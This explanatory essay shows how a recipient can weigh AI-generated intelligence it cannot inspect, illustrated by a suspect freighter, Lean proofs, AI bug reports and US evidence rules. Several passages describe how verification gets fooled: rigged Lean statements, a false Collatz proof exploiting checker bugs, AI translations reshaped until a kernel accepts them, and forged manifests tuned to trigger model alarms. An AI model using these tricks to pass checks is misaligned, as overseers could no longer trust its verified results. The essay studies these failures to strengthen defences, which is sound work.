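The relying party should ask which lines of the manifest support the conclusion. A customs officer can judge whether a listed part has a civilian use without knowing anything about the software. The model's explanation may still be a good argument and worth reading, but it isn't a record of what happened inside the model.

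Models also make circular reporting much easier. Suppose two allies each send the coalition member a report on the freighter, and it trusts both allies completely. If the reports are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 45, together they have a ratio of 45 × 45 = 2,025, which raises the 1% prior to about 95%. That is enough to justify boarding. But if both allies bought the same commercial model and gave it the same manifest, the second report may be little more than a copy of the first, which would leave the probability near 31%. This can happen even if both allies are honest and neither knows that the other uses the model. Different models can also make the same mistakes, but asking each ally for the name of its model may at least reveal that they share one.

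The loop can also run through a database. One system's output goes into the files, another system reads it as an ordinary record, and a second report cites it as an extra source. Hughes and colleagues describe the same danger in chains of models, where each model's errors feed into the next.

### What senior officials asked for

In 2023 British intelligence bodies commissioned the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to study how analysts should present AI-based findings to ministers and senior officials. Hughes and colleagues at the institute held interviews and focus groups with 30 people from government over seven months. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a simulated threat to an election, using results from a fictional but technically plausible AI classifier.

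The officials were more suspicious of the AI findings than they usually were of other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why, and they wanted confirmation from sources that a person could interpret. They would start an investigation because of an AI finding, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone. Only a minority asked how the designers had trained and tested the system. The technically confident participants led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel confident deciding anything.

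Hughes and colleagues recommended a layered report, with a main text that anyone can follow and technical details available on request. In the main text, analysts would summarize the model's accuracy and past consistency as a single "statistical confidence" rating. They also proposed short expert briefings before major decisions and a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems.

These findings come from a small group in one scenario in early 2024. The participants knew that researchers were watching them and that AI had produced the results. Officials who looked at the report on the Chinese ship in 2026 had no such warning. Attitudes may also have changed since 2024 as people became more familiar with AI. The researchers expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became more common.

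The study left out intelligence from allies, and one of its conclusions does not apply there. Participants generally agreed that a final report usually needs to say little more than that AI played a part, because the analyst who wrote it remains responsible for checking the error rates. A minister can rely on that analyst, who works for the same government and can inspect the system, but a coalition member has no such analyst. If it receives only one combined rating, it can't tell whether the partner marked the system down for missing guilty ships or for accusing innocent ones, and the difference matters a great deal to someone about to board.

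### Rules on labeling AI since 2024

The United States has since written some of this into policy. Federal News Network reported that an ODNI standard signed in December 2024 covers citations for open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI. According to Pangea Research, analysts must now cite AI tools as sources, in enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed. Pangea Research also gives good reasons for recording the model version, prompt and settings, since changing any of them can change the result.

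ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, goes further by requiring intelligence agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. It makes an exception where operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent this, and a partner that doesn't want to disclose its use of AI could easily invoke that exception. The labeling rule also excludes free public AI tools that an agency uses lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as the public. An analyst who uses a free chatbot to draft an unclassified report on the freighter might therefore not have to label it under this directive.

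Labels have probably not become routine. An intelligence bill before the U.S. Congress in May 2026 would have officials examine whether agencies should identify AI-generated or materially AI-modified intelligence at all, and how to preserve that identification as the material circulates. Another section of the bill (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026) concerns clear labels on AI outputs used in targeting. Legislators would have little reason to ask for either if the 2025 rule were working well. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) describes new policies and standards whose stated purpose is to speed up adoption.

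An "AI-generated" label would have helped with the Chinese ship, because it would have given officials a reason to look harder. But it gives the coalition member almost no help in deciding whether to believe a particular claim. For that, the member needs something closer to the endnotes of ICD 206.

### A cover sheet for the freighter

The coalition member could send the partner a one-page form to return with every assessment. The middle column below shows how the partner might fill it in for the freighter.

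| Item | Partner's entry | What it can give without exposing its sources |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Cargo-analysis software, version 4.2; no other AI | Everything, using a permanent code name if the real one is secret |
| Question put | "Does this manifest list any controlled goods?" One run, standard alarm threshold | The number of runs and the threshold always; the wording unless it reveals a tip |
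| Inputs by type | One handwritten manifest, nine days old; two intercepted messages; commercial tracking data | Type, number and age, in broader terms if necessary; not the documents |
| Human edits | Analyst translated the manifest and shortened the summary; a colleague reviewed the alarm | Everything, with job titles in place of names |
| Confidence and its basis | Very likely, assuming that one in ten such ships carries contraband. Moderate confidence, because the case depends on one manifest | The assumptions and reasoning; not the secret evidence behind them |
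| Known weaknesses | Tested only on typed English manifests | Those that affect this case; a full list could help smugglers |
| Other reports from the same system | One other report on this ship, from the same manifest | The number, and whether they share inputs; perhaps not who received them |

The items are most useful in combination. Here the partner lists a handwritten manifest under inputs and reports under weaknesses that it tested its software only on typed ones. The coalition member can then tell, without seeing the software or the manifest, that the 90% and 2% error rates may not apply to this freighter.

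The entry on confidence is also less alarming than it looks. With a prior of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 45, the probability of prohibited cargo is 83%, which fits "very likely" in the American terms. The coalition member thinks that only one in a hundred such ships carries prohibited cargo, so for them the same evidence gives a probability of 31%. Without the stated prior, the two governments could argue about the quality of the software when they disagree about how common smuggling is.

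Secrecy matters most for the inputs. A smuggler who learned that the partner had two intercepted messages might work out which phone was being intercepted and get rid of it. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief distinguishes provenance, where data came from, from lineage, what happened to it afterwards. A partner can often disclose much of the lineage while protecting the provenance. It could say that somebody photographed a document, a program transcribed it and an analyst translated it, without saying whose office it came from. Knowing these steps helps because a transcription error can turn an innocent part number into a controlled one.

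The last item is worth insisting on because no recipient can reconstruct it alone. A partner that objects that originator control prevents it from discussing what it sent to others can still answer yes or no when asked whether an ally's report came from the same system or the same manifest. In the earlier example, that answer makes the difference between 95% and 31%.

The sheet alone doesn't prove that its entries are true. A dishonest partner can write "one run" after running the system five times, and an honest one may not know that its contractor changed the model last week. Still, an official who has to enter a specific number is more likely to check it than one who signs a general assurance, and a specific entry can later be shown to be false in a way that a vague one can't.

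Blank entries are also evidence, but their weight depends on the item. A partner that won't name the type of intercept is probably just protecting a source. Disclosing the number of runs wouldn't expose a source, so a refusal to give it is harder to explain innocently. If that refusal raised the coalition member's estimate of d from 5% to 20%, the probability of prohibited cargo would fall from 12% to about 4%, too low to justify even the inspection in port.

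## Checking the conclusion instead of the system

The cover sheet helps a relying party judge a conclusion that it can't check. Some conclusions are hard to find but easy to check, and for those the recipient needs to know very little about the system. If a partner's AI reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, even if the partner ran the AI fifty times or lied about which program it used. Once the recipient has a check that false claims can't pass, d no longer matters.

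### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians had trouble relying on each other's conclusions long before AI. No researcher can personally verify every result, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out. Lean, a proof checker that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, does much of the verification for them. Someone writes the theorem and its whole proof in Lean's formal language, and a small part of Lean, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic from the axioms or earlier results. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs, which means the reader has to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof.

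Writing proofs in this form used to be very slow. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Nobody is going to read its 13 million lines, but a computer can check them all.

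On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, written by a model it had not released. Mathematicians, much like the coalition member, had conclusions from a system they couldn't question. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. The Xena Project notes that none of the three had Lean code.

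A kernel catches mistakes like a sign error that breaks an argument. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's earlier warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". But three withdrawals are too few to measure how much safer the formalized papers are, and OpenAI may have started by formalizing the results it was most sure of.

### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

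The kernel checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean. A person still has to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. The Xena Project gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake quickly, since nobody could prove the statement.

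A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built one from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misleading version subtracts the target from the sum of the primes and requires the result to be zero. But Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 upward. All six kernels accepted the proof. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* also warn that if nothing can satisfy a theorem's conditions, any conclusion can be proved. For example, one could prove any claim about four-sided triangles, because none exist.

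Honest people also publish code that doesn't prove everything stated in the accompanying text. The Xena Project found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, yet thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

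The amount of work needed for the comparison varies enormously. One 199-page OpenAI paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so Leech, Fraser and Grietzer see little room for rigging (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups from the company Axiom Math depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

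A recipient can avoid part of the problem by writing the statement to be proved. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, recommends this for any proof that might be deceptive, including unreviewed AI proofs. The recipient writes the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the other party fills it in. A tool called comparator then checks that the theorem and its definitions are unchanged, and that the proof passes the kernels without extra axioms. Writing the question would also help with the freighter, because "Does the manifest list any item on this control list?" has a much clearer meaning than "Is the cargo consistent with a weapons program?"

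Checking a conclusion doesn't check the explanation that comes with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to the Lean version. An AI that translates a flawed argument can change it until Lean's kernel accepts it. The theorem is still proved if the formal statement is right, but someone who reuses the written argument could go wrong. Similarly, a coalition member could be right to stop the freighter and then misjudge the next ship by following the partner's reasoning.

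### Software flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was skilled at hacking, and used it to look for flaws in open-source software. British government researchers tested the model, but many maintainers of the affected programs received reports from a system they couldn't use.

Maintainers who could not inspect Claude Mythos Preview could still check its bug reports. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program many video services rely on. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and also uses 65,535 to mean "no slice". A frame with 65,536 slices contains a real slice with that number, which makes FFmpeg write to the wrong part of memory and crash. Human reviewers and automated tests had missed this for years.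 The search that found this and several other FFmpeg flaws took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. To confirm the flaw, a maintainer needs only one specially made video file and a tool that detects bad memory access.

Anthropic's public dashboard gives these counts for 2 November 2026, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
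| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic engaged the firms and prioritized the most serious findings, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates they haven't reviewed. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 disclosed findings to maintainers without outside review, and warns that some may be false positives.

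The number of patches is low largely because fixes take time, so it doesn't suggest that the other reports are wrong. But each patch is good evidence of a real problem, because a maintainer who knows the code decided that something needed fixing.

Maintainers can check that a flaw exists more easily than they can judge how serious it is. Outside reviewers gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of the 198 reports that Carlini and colleagues counted in April. A crash also helps only when there is a flaw to show. If the model finds nothing, the maintainer has nothing to run. Likewise, if a partner reports that a ship is clean, the coalition member has nothing to look for.

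### Hash commitments

Anthropic couldn't describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers, but it wanted to be able to show later that it had already found them. It used hash commitments. A hash commitment is a short published code that fixes the content of a hidden document, so that nobody can change the document before revealing it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The owner finishes the document, such as a report on a software flaw.
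2. The owner runs its exact text through a public formula called a hash function. The one in Anthropic's ledger always gives a code of 128 letters and digits.
3. The owner publishes the code and keeps the document secret.
4. When the owner later reveals the document, anyone can run it through the same formula and see whether the codes match.

Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same code. Nobody can work backward from the code to the text either, but someone who suspects that the text is "The freighter carries prohibited cargo" can test that guess by hashing the sentence and comparing the codes. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random string to the document before hashing it.

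Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. A new entry shows only a code and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings after reporting the flaw, and names the software when the disclosure period ends. If it withdraws an entry, the code stays on the list with a mark, so the company can't delete its mistakes unnoticed.

The date comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day anyone computed or listed the code. An outsider can be sure only that the document existed by the time someone independent saw the code. If the partner sent its assessment to the coalition member with a code for the manifest, question and output, the coalition member could later testify to when the code arrived. The freighter's owner could then confirm in court that nobody had rewritten those documents after the boarding.

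None of this shows that the documents are true, because a false report produces an equally valid code. A dishonest partner could commit to two reports, one accusing the freighter and one clearing it, and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. The recipient can prevent that by requiring the partner to reveal every commitment it made about the ship. The partner would need a zero-knowledge proof to prove something about a document without revealing it.

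### Breaking a judgment into parts

No proof checker or crash test can show whether the freighter's owner knows about the cargo and intends it for a weapons program. But a judgment of intent usually rests on more ordinary claims, several of which a relying party can often check within hours. Suppose the partner's full assessment is that the freighter loaded controlled machine parts on 3 March, switched off its tracking signal for nine hours, and is taking the parts to a front company with the owner's knowledge.

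| Claim | How to check it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The manifest lists a certain part number | Get the loading port's own copy | Whether the manifest is accurate |
| The part is controlled | Look it up in the public control list | Whether this buyer has a civilian use for it |
| The ship was at certain coordinates on 3 March | Compare port records and commercial satellite images | What it loaded there |
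| Its signal stopped for nine hours | Compare commercial tracking data | Why it stopped |
| The buyer is a front company | Look up its address and directors | Who really controls it |
| The owner knows | No quick check | Nearly everything |

Checking the conclusion works only if the partner gives details that someone can look up, such as a part number instead of "sensitive components". The relying party should choose which details to check, because a partner that wants the ship boarded would pick ones it knows are true. An official with the manifest for the Chinese ship could have compared it with the report's description of the cargo without knowing that a chatbot had been involved.

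A false detail is strong evidence against the assessment. If the port has no record of the freighter on 3 March, somebody may have forged an input or the AI may have invented the visit. The coalition member should not board the freighter until the partner explains the discrepancy.

Confirming that a detail is true adds less evidence than it seems to. Ships carrying legal cargo also lose their tracking signals, and the partner's system probably already used the nine-hour gap, so the relying party would be counting the same evidence twice. Confirming the details mainly makes it less likely that the report rests on forged or invented material. If this lowered d from 5% to 1%, the probability of prohibited cargo would rise from 12% to 23%, still far below what boarding requires.

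### What a second system adds

A relying party that can't check enough of the parts might ask whether a second AI system agrees. Even without circular reporting, the two systems may have learned from similar data and may tend to be wrong on the same cases. This tendency, called correlated error, makes their agreement weaker evidence that the conclusion is correct.

Suppose both systems have the same detection rate h and false-alarm rate f. Write r for the correlation between their results, separately among guilty ships and among clean ones. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if the systems always agree. Then:

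likelihood ratio of two alarms = [h² + r × h × (1 − h)] / [f² + r × f × (1 − f)]

The numerator is the chance that both systems flag a guilty ship, and the denominator is the chance that both flag a clean one. With rates of 90% and 2%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.855 / 0.0102, or about 84. The next table uses the 1% prior, with d assumed to be zero for both partners.

| Correlation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of prohibited cargo |
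|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,025 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 347 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 192 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 84 | 46% |
| 1 | 45 | 31% |

Because false alarms are rare, even a small correlation between the systems greatly reduces the value of a second alarm. An independent system would repeat the first system's false alarm 2% of the time, but at a correlation of 0.5 it would do so 51% of the time. Once the correlation exceeds about 0.12, two alarms no longer reach the 75% threshold for boarding. Distrust of the partners also lowers the probability. If the systems were fully independent but each partner had a separate 5% chance of sending the report whether or not its system had raised an alarm, the probability would be about 63% instead of 95%.

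Language models tend to share mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, random choice would produce a match only 33% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

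The best models of 2026 are far more accurate than the ones in those studies, but the trend gives no reason to expect their remaining mistakes to be independent. The 60% figure also can't serve as r in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. To estimate r for cargo, a relying party could have both systems assess ships that it knows to be clean, and measure what share of the first system's false alarms the second repeats. When false alarms are rare, that share is close to r.

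Different proof checkers can accept the same false proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about number sequences. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a checker written separately by another programmer. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the false proof exploited both (De Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developer had carried over the relevant part of Lean's design. According to the official release note, the bug could also get past comparator (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, 2026).

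Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. De Moura argues that independent checking still works, since getting past both programs took two separate bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more skeptical and knows of no case where an independent checker caught such an error after the main kernel missed it. Such errors are rare, so there may have been few chances to catch one.

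The Collatz episode suggests that two systems' errors can be far more correlated on a case designed to fool both than on ordinary cases. A commercial rival who wanted to frame the freighter's owner could test several versions of a forged manifest on public models and plant the one that set off the most alarms. A second system that uses different evidence, such as satellite images of the loading, would be much harder to fool this way than another model reading the same manifest.

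A second opinion can still be useful when the systems are correlated, because it may disagree. If the first system flags the freighter and the second, with the same error rates, does not, the likelihood ratio is [h × (1 − h)] / [f × (1 − f)], or about 4.6. Correlation makes disagreement rarer, but it cancels out of this formula, so it doesn't change how much a disagreement lowers the probability of prohibited cargo. That probability would fall from 31% to about 4%, slightly too low to justify even the port inspection.

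## Judging the partner's evidence of accuracy

When a relying party can't check the conclusion itself, it has to rely on the partner's claim that the system is usually right. For the freighter, that claim is a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. How far the relying party can trust these rates depends on who measured them and which ships they used. Courts have judged similar claims about chemists, fingerprint examiners and DNA laboratories for decades, and a relying party can learn from both their rules and their mistakes.

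### How American judges decide whether to hear a method

Under a rule dating from 1923, many American courts admitted a scientific technique if the experts in its field generally accepted it. The Supreme Court replaced that rule for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a lawsuit over whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. It told trial judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable, and suggested that they consider:

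- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for how people use it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

A judge weighs these factors, and a method doesn't have to satisfy all of them. For example, the judge may admit a method whose error rate nobody has measured.

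Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each of four requirements: it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury, according to Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026).

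The last requirement would be the hardest to meet in the freighter assessment, because the partner tested its software only on typed manifests and the freighter's manifest is handwritten.

Rule 702 puts the burden on whoever offers the evidence. English courts, by contrast, long presumed that a computer was working properly, which helped to convict innocent people in the Post Office Horizon scandal. Rule 702 still sets a low bar. A judge who thinks a method is slightly more likely than not to be reliable can let the jury hear the evidence, and the jury may then give it little weight. If the partner says that a court has admitted evidence from its software, the coalition member can take some reassurance from that, but learns very little about whether the false-alarm rate is 2% or 10%.

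### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, so if the prosecutor calls an expert who relied on the partner's software, the judge can examine the software through the expert. But the prosecutor might call the technician who typed in the manifest and printed the answer. The technician offers no expert opinion, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. Furman gives the example of face recognition evidence from someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

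The committee published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. As quoted in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), the rule would hold machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert to the same four requirements, if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* describes a hypothetical malpractice suit in which one side presents an AI's diagnostic report concluding that the doctor missed something. A human expert who reached that conclusion would have to defend the method, but without a new rule the report might not get the same scrutiny.

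Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee in May 2026 that defenders already see such evidence. She distinguished software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that infers relationships between the people in those contents. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that under existing law a judge could admit the AI tool's output through an ordinary witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

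The public was much less enthusiastic about the draft. Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, 3 fully supported it, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Justice Department said that the problem had not yet arisen in court and that it would prefer to have no Rule 707. AAJ (2026), the American trial lawyers' association, doubted that judges would apply the rule consistently, partly because of a vague exception for "simple scientific instruments". The official examples included a mercury thermometer, which isn't a machine that generates anything.

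Critics also disagreed about whether the rule was too strict or too lax. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* objects that judges would have to become experts on training data. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Objections like this reflect a concern that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert might look like permission not to call one. For its January hearing, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published testimony quoting a call for a rule "custom-made for its purpose" instead of one borrowed from the rule for human experts.

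The committee rewrote the draft in response. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, drops the exception for instruments and requires advance notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets the court accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". The accompanying note tells judges to ask whether:

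- the training data represent the population in the case
- someone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- records exist that would let others reproduce or audit the output
- independent evaluators have tested the system, and they and the opponent have access to it
- the opponent has learned enough about how and why it works

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send this version out for another round of comment. Furman's report to the Standing Committee, which oversees it and met in early June, recommended no action for the time being. The committee planned to present the draft to technical experts and lawyers at a fall conference, which Lexvisio (2026) dates to 15 October. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, LCJ, a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers, describes the meeting's purpose as evaluating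 whether the rule and a companion rule on deepfakes are necessary.

Officials have issued no new rule this fall. On 16 October, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned about fabricated evidence, although only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. Before the conference, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. Ontario is moving faster. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has draft rules on AI-generated evidence and expected to have the text in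 November.

The committee's note is a good short checklist that a coalition member can use now, whether or not the rule ever takes effect. Most accuracy claims fail its second item, validation in similar circumstances.

### What a validation study needs

A validation study measures a method's error rates by testing it on cases whose true answers are known. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised the White House, gave the first detailed official statement of what such a study needs. PCAST reviewed forensic methods that compare patterns, such as fingerprints, bullets and DNA mixtures. It asked first whether studies had shown that a method works and measured its error rates, and then whether the examiner had applied it properly in the case at hand. PCAST held that an examiner's experience and confidence could not replace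 those measurements.

Test cases with known answers are harder to get for ships than for fingerprints. A researcher can ask volunteers for fingerprints and know whose they are, but someone has to open a ship's containers to know what it is carrying. Suppose 100 guilty ships pass through the partner's waters and the software flags 60 of them. Customs officers search those 60 and find the cargo. They search few of the other ships and catch 7 more guilty ones by luck. The partner now knows of 67 guilty ships, 60 of which its software flagged, so it honestly reports a detection rate of 90%. The true rate is 60%, but the partner doesn't know about the other 33 guilty ships.

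The test cases must also be as difficult as the real ones. PCAST relied on two studies of fingerprint examiners. In one, from the FBI, examiners wrongly declared a match about once in 604 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people. In the other, from the Miami-Dade police, they did so about once in 24. The studies used different prints and examiners, and some of the Miami mistakes may have been clerical, so neither number is the error rate of fingerprint examination in general. But a prosecutor or defense lawyer could still cite whichever study favored their side.

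A single study can also produce several error rates, depending on which results count. In an Ames Laboratory study of cartridge cases, examiners made 2,178 comparisons between cases fired from different guns. They correctly excluded 1,421, wrongly matched 22 and called 735 inconclusive.

| How to treat the 735 inconclusive answers | False-match rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable answers | 1.0% |
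| Leave them out | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 35% |

PCAST left inconclusive answers out. The last row is too harsh, since an inconclusive answer doesn't send anyone to prison. But examiners who know they are being tested can avoid mistakes by calling the hard comparisons inconclusive, and they might be bolder in a real case. Readers need all three counts, not just "1%", to choose how to treat these answers. If researchers publish their data, others can recount miscounted answers, but no reanalysis can add the difficult ships that a test left out. This distinction was the subject of a talk at the *12th International Conference on Forensic Inference and Statistics* (2026).

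PCAST also wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee the tests, choose the analysis before seeing the results, and let other scientists examine the data. It wanted several groups to get similar answers. Even an honest developer can report a flattering number. If it tries twenty alarm thresholds on the same ships and reports the one that did best, some of that performance is luck, and the software will do worse on the next set.

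Finally, the study has to match the case. Many crime-scene samples contain DNA from several people, and laboratories use software to work out whether a suspect's could be among them. PCAST accepted this software only for mixtures of up to three people, with enough DNA in total and at least 20% of it from the person of interest. It found that nobody had adequately shown the software to be right outside those limits. In the 2016 murder prosecution of Oral Nicholas Hillary in New York, the judge excluded a result from one such program, STRmix, because the laboratory that had processed the samples had never validated the program for its own conditions.

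### The replies to PCAST

The Justice Department refused to adopt PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit, and prosecutors' organizations attacked the report. In a 2021 statement, the department argued that PCAST had treated one study design as the only acceptable one. It said that scientists can establish validity in other ways, and that an average error rate across many examiners may not describe the one who worked on a particular case.

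The last point is fair, and it also applies to software, because a 2% average over all ships may not hold for this ship. But the point is a reason to want more measurements under more conditions, and the department mostly used it to defend methods that had few measurements.

The developers of STRmix gave a better reply by collecting more data. In 2018 Jo-Anne Bright and colleagues published validation results from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures of three to six people, well beyond the three-person mixtures that PCAST had accepted. As expected, the program distinguished contributors from other people less clearly when there was little DNA or when many people had contributed. The study did less to meet the demand for independent testers, because the program's developers led the publication and the laboratories were users of the program.

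The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then reviewed the field, publishing a draft in 2021 and a final version in 2024. According to the draft, outsiders did not have enough public data to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is, including the software. Laboratories had run plenty of tests but mostly published summaries. A reader can't use a summary to pick out the tests that resemble a given case, such as a four-person mixture with a faint contributor. A coalition member who has only the partner's 90% and 2% figures is in the same position.

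### Two programs and one DNA sample

STRmix and its competitor TrueAllele both report a likelihood ratio instead of a simple match. In one federal criminal case, experts ran both programs on the same item of evidence. William Thompson, who led the 2003 paper on DNA false positives, analyzed the results in 2023. Both results favored the hypothesis that the person was not a contributor. STRmix gave a ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave ratios from 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. TrueAllele's ratios were therefore at least 50,000 times as large.

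Thompson traced the difference one genetic location at a time. The programs used different thresholds for deciding which faint signals to count, estimated different proportions for the contributors and made different modeling assumptions. At some locations, TrueAllele also assigned its ratio by an ad hoc procedure. None of these choices was an obvious mistake. Thompson concluded that such results depend on many connected assumptions that can be disputed, and that developers should test the programs on known samples closely resembling the evidence.

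In the developers' defense, both programs' ratios pointed in the same direction, which is what usually matters most to a defendant. The programs also handled the faint signals differently by design, so they were not really analyzing the same data, and two careful people with different data should give different ratios. This explains the disagreement, but a jury still wouldn't know which number to use. With even prior odds, a ratio of 24 leaves a 4% chance that the person did contribute, and a ratio of a million leaves practically none.

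A relying party can test such ratios, at least up to a point. If a program's ratios are correct, people who really are contributors should get a ratio of 24 or more against them being contributors at most once in 24 times. In general:

chance of a misleading ratio of x or more ≤ 1/x

A study with ten thousand true contributors is large enough to show whether a program breaks this rule at 24, but not whether the rule holds at 16.7 million. At that ratio, we would expect less than one such mistake from a good program, and also from one that exaggerated its ratios a thousandfold. Very large ratios therefore depend on the model's assumptions in a range that nobody has tested. If the partner claims that its evidence about the freighter is "a million times more likely" if the ship is guilty, the coalition member should ask how many clean ships the partner tested.

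### Admitted without an error rate, and excluded without one

Roman Sterlingov went on trial in Washington in 2024 for running Bitcoin Fog, a service that hid the origin of bitcoin payments. Prosecutors said it had moved more than 1.2 million bitcoin. Part of their case came from Reactor, Chainalysis software that groups bitcoin addresses likely to belong to one owner. One of its rules is that when several addresses pay into a single transaction, the same person probably controls all of them. Another is based on patterns in how a service handles its change, and applying it requires more judgment.

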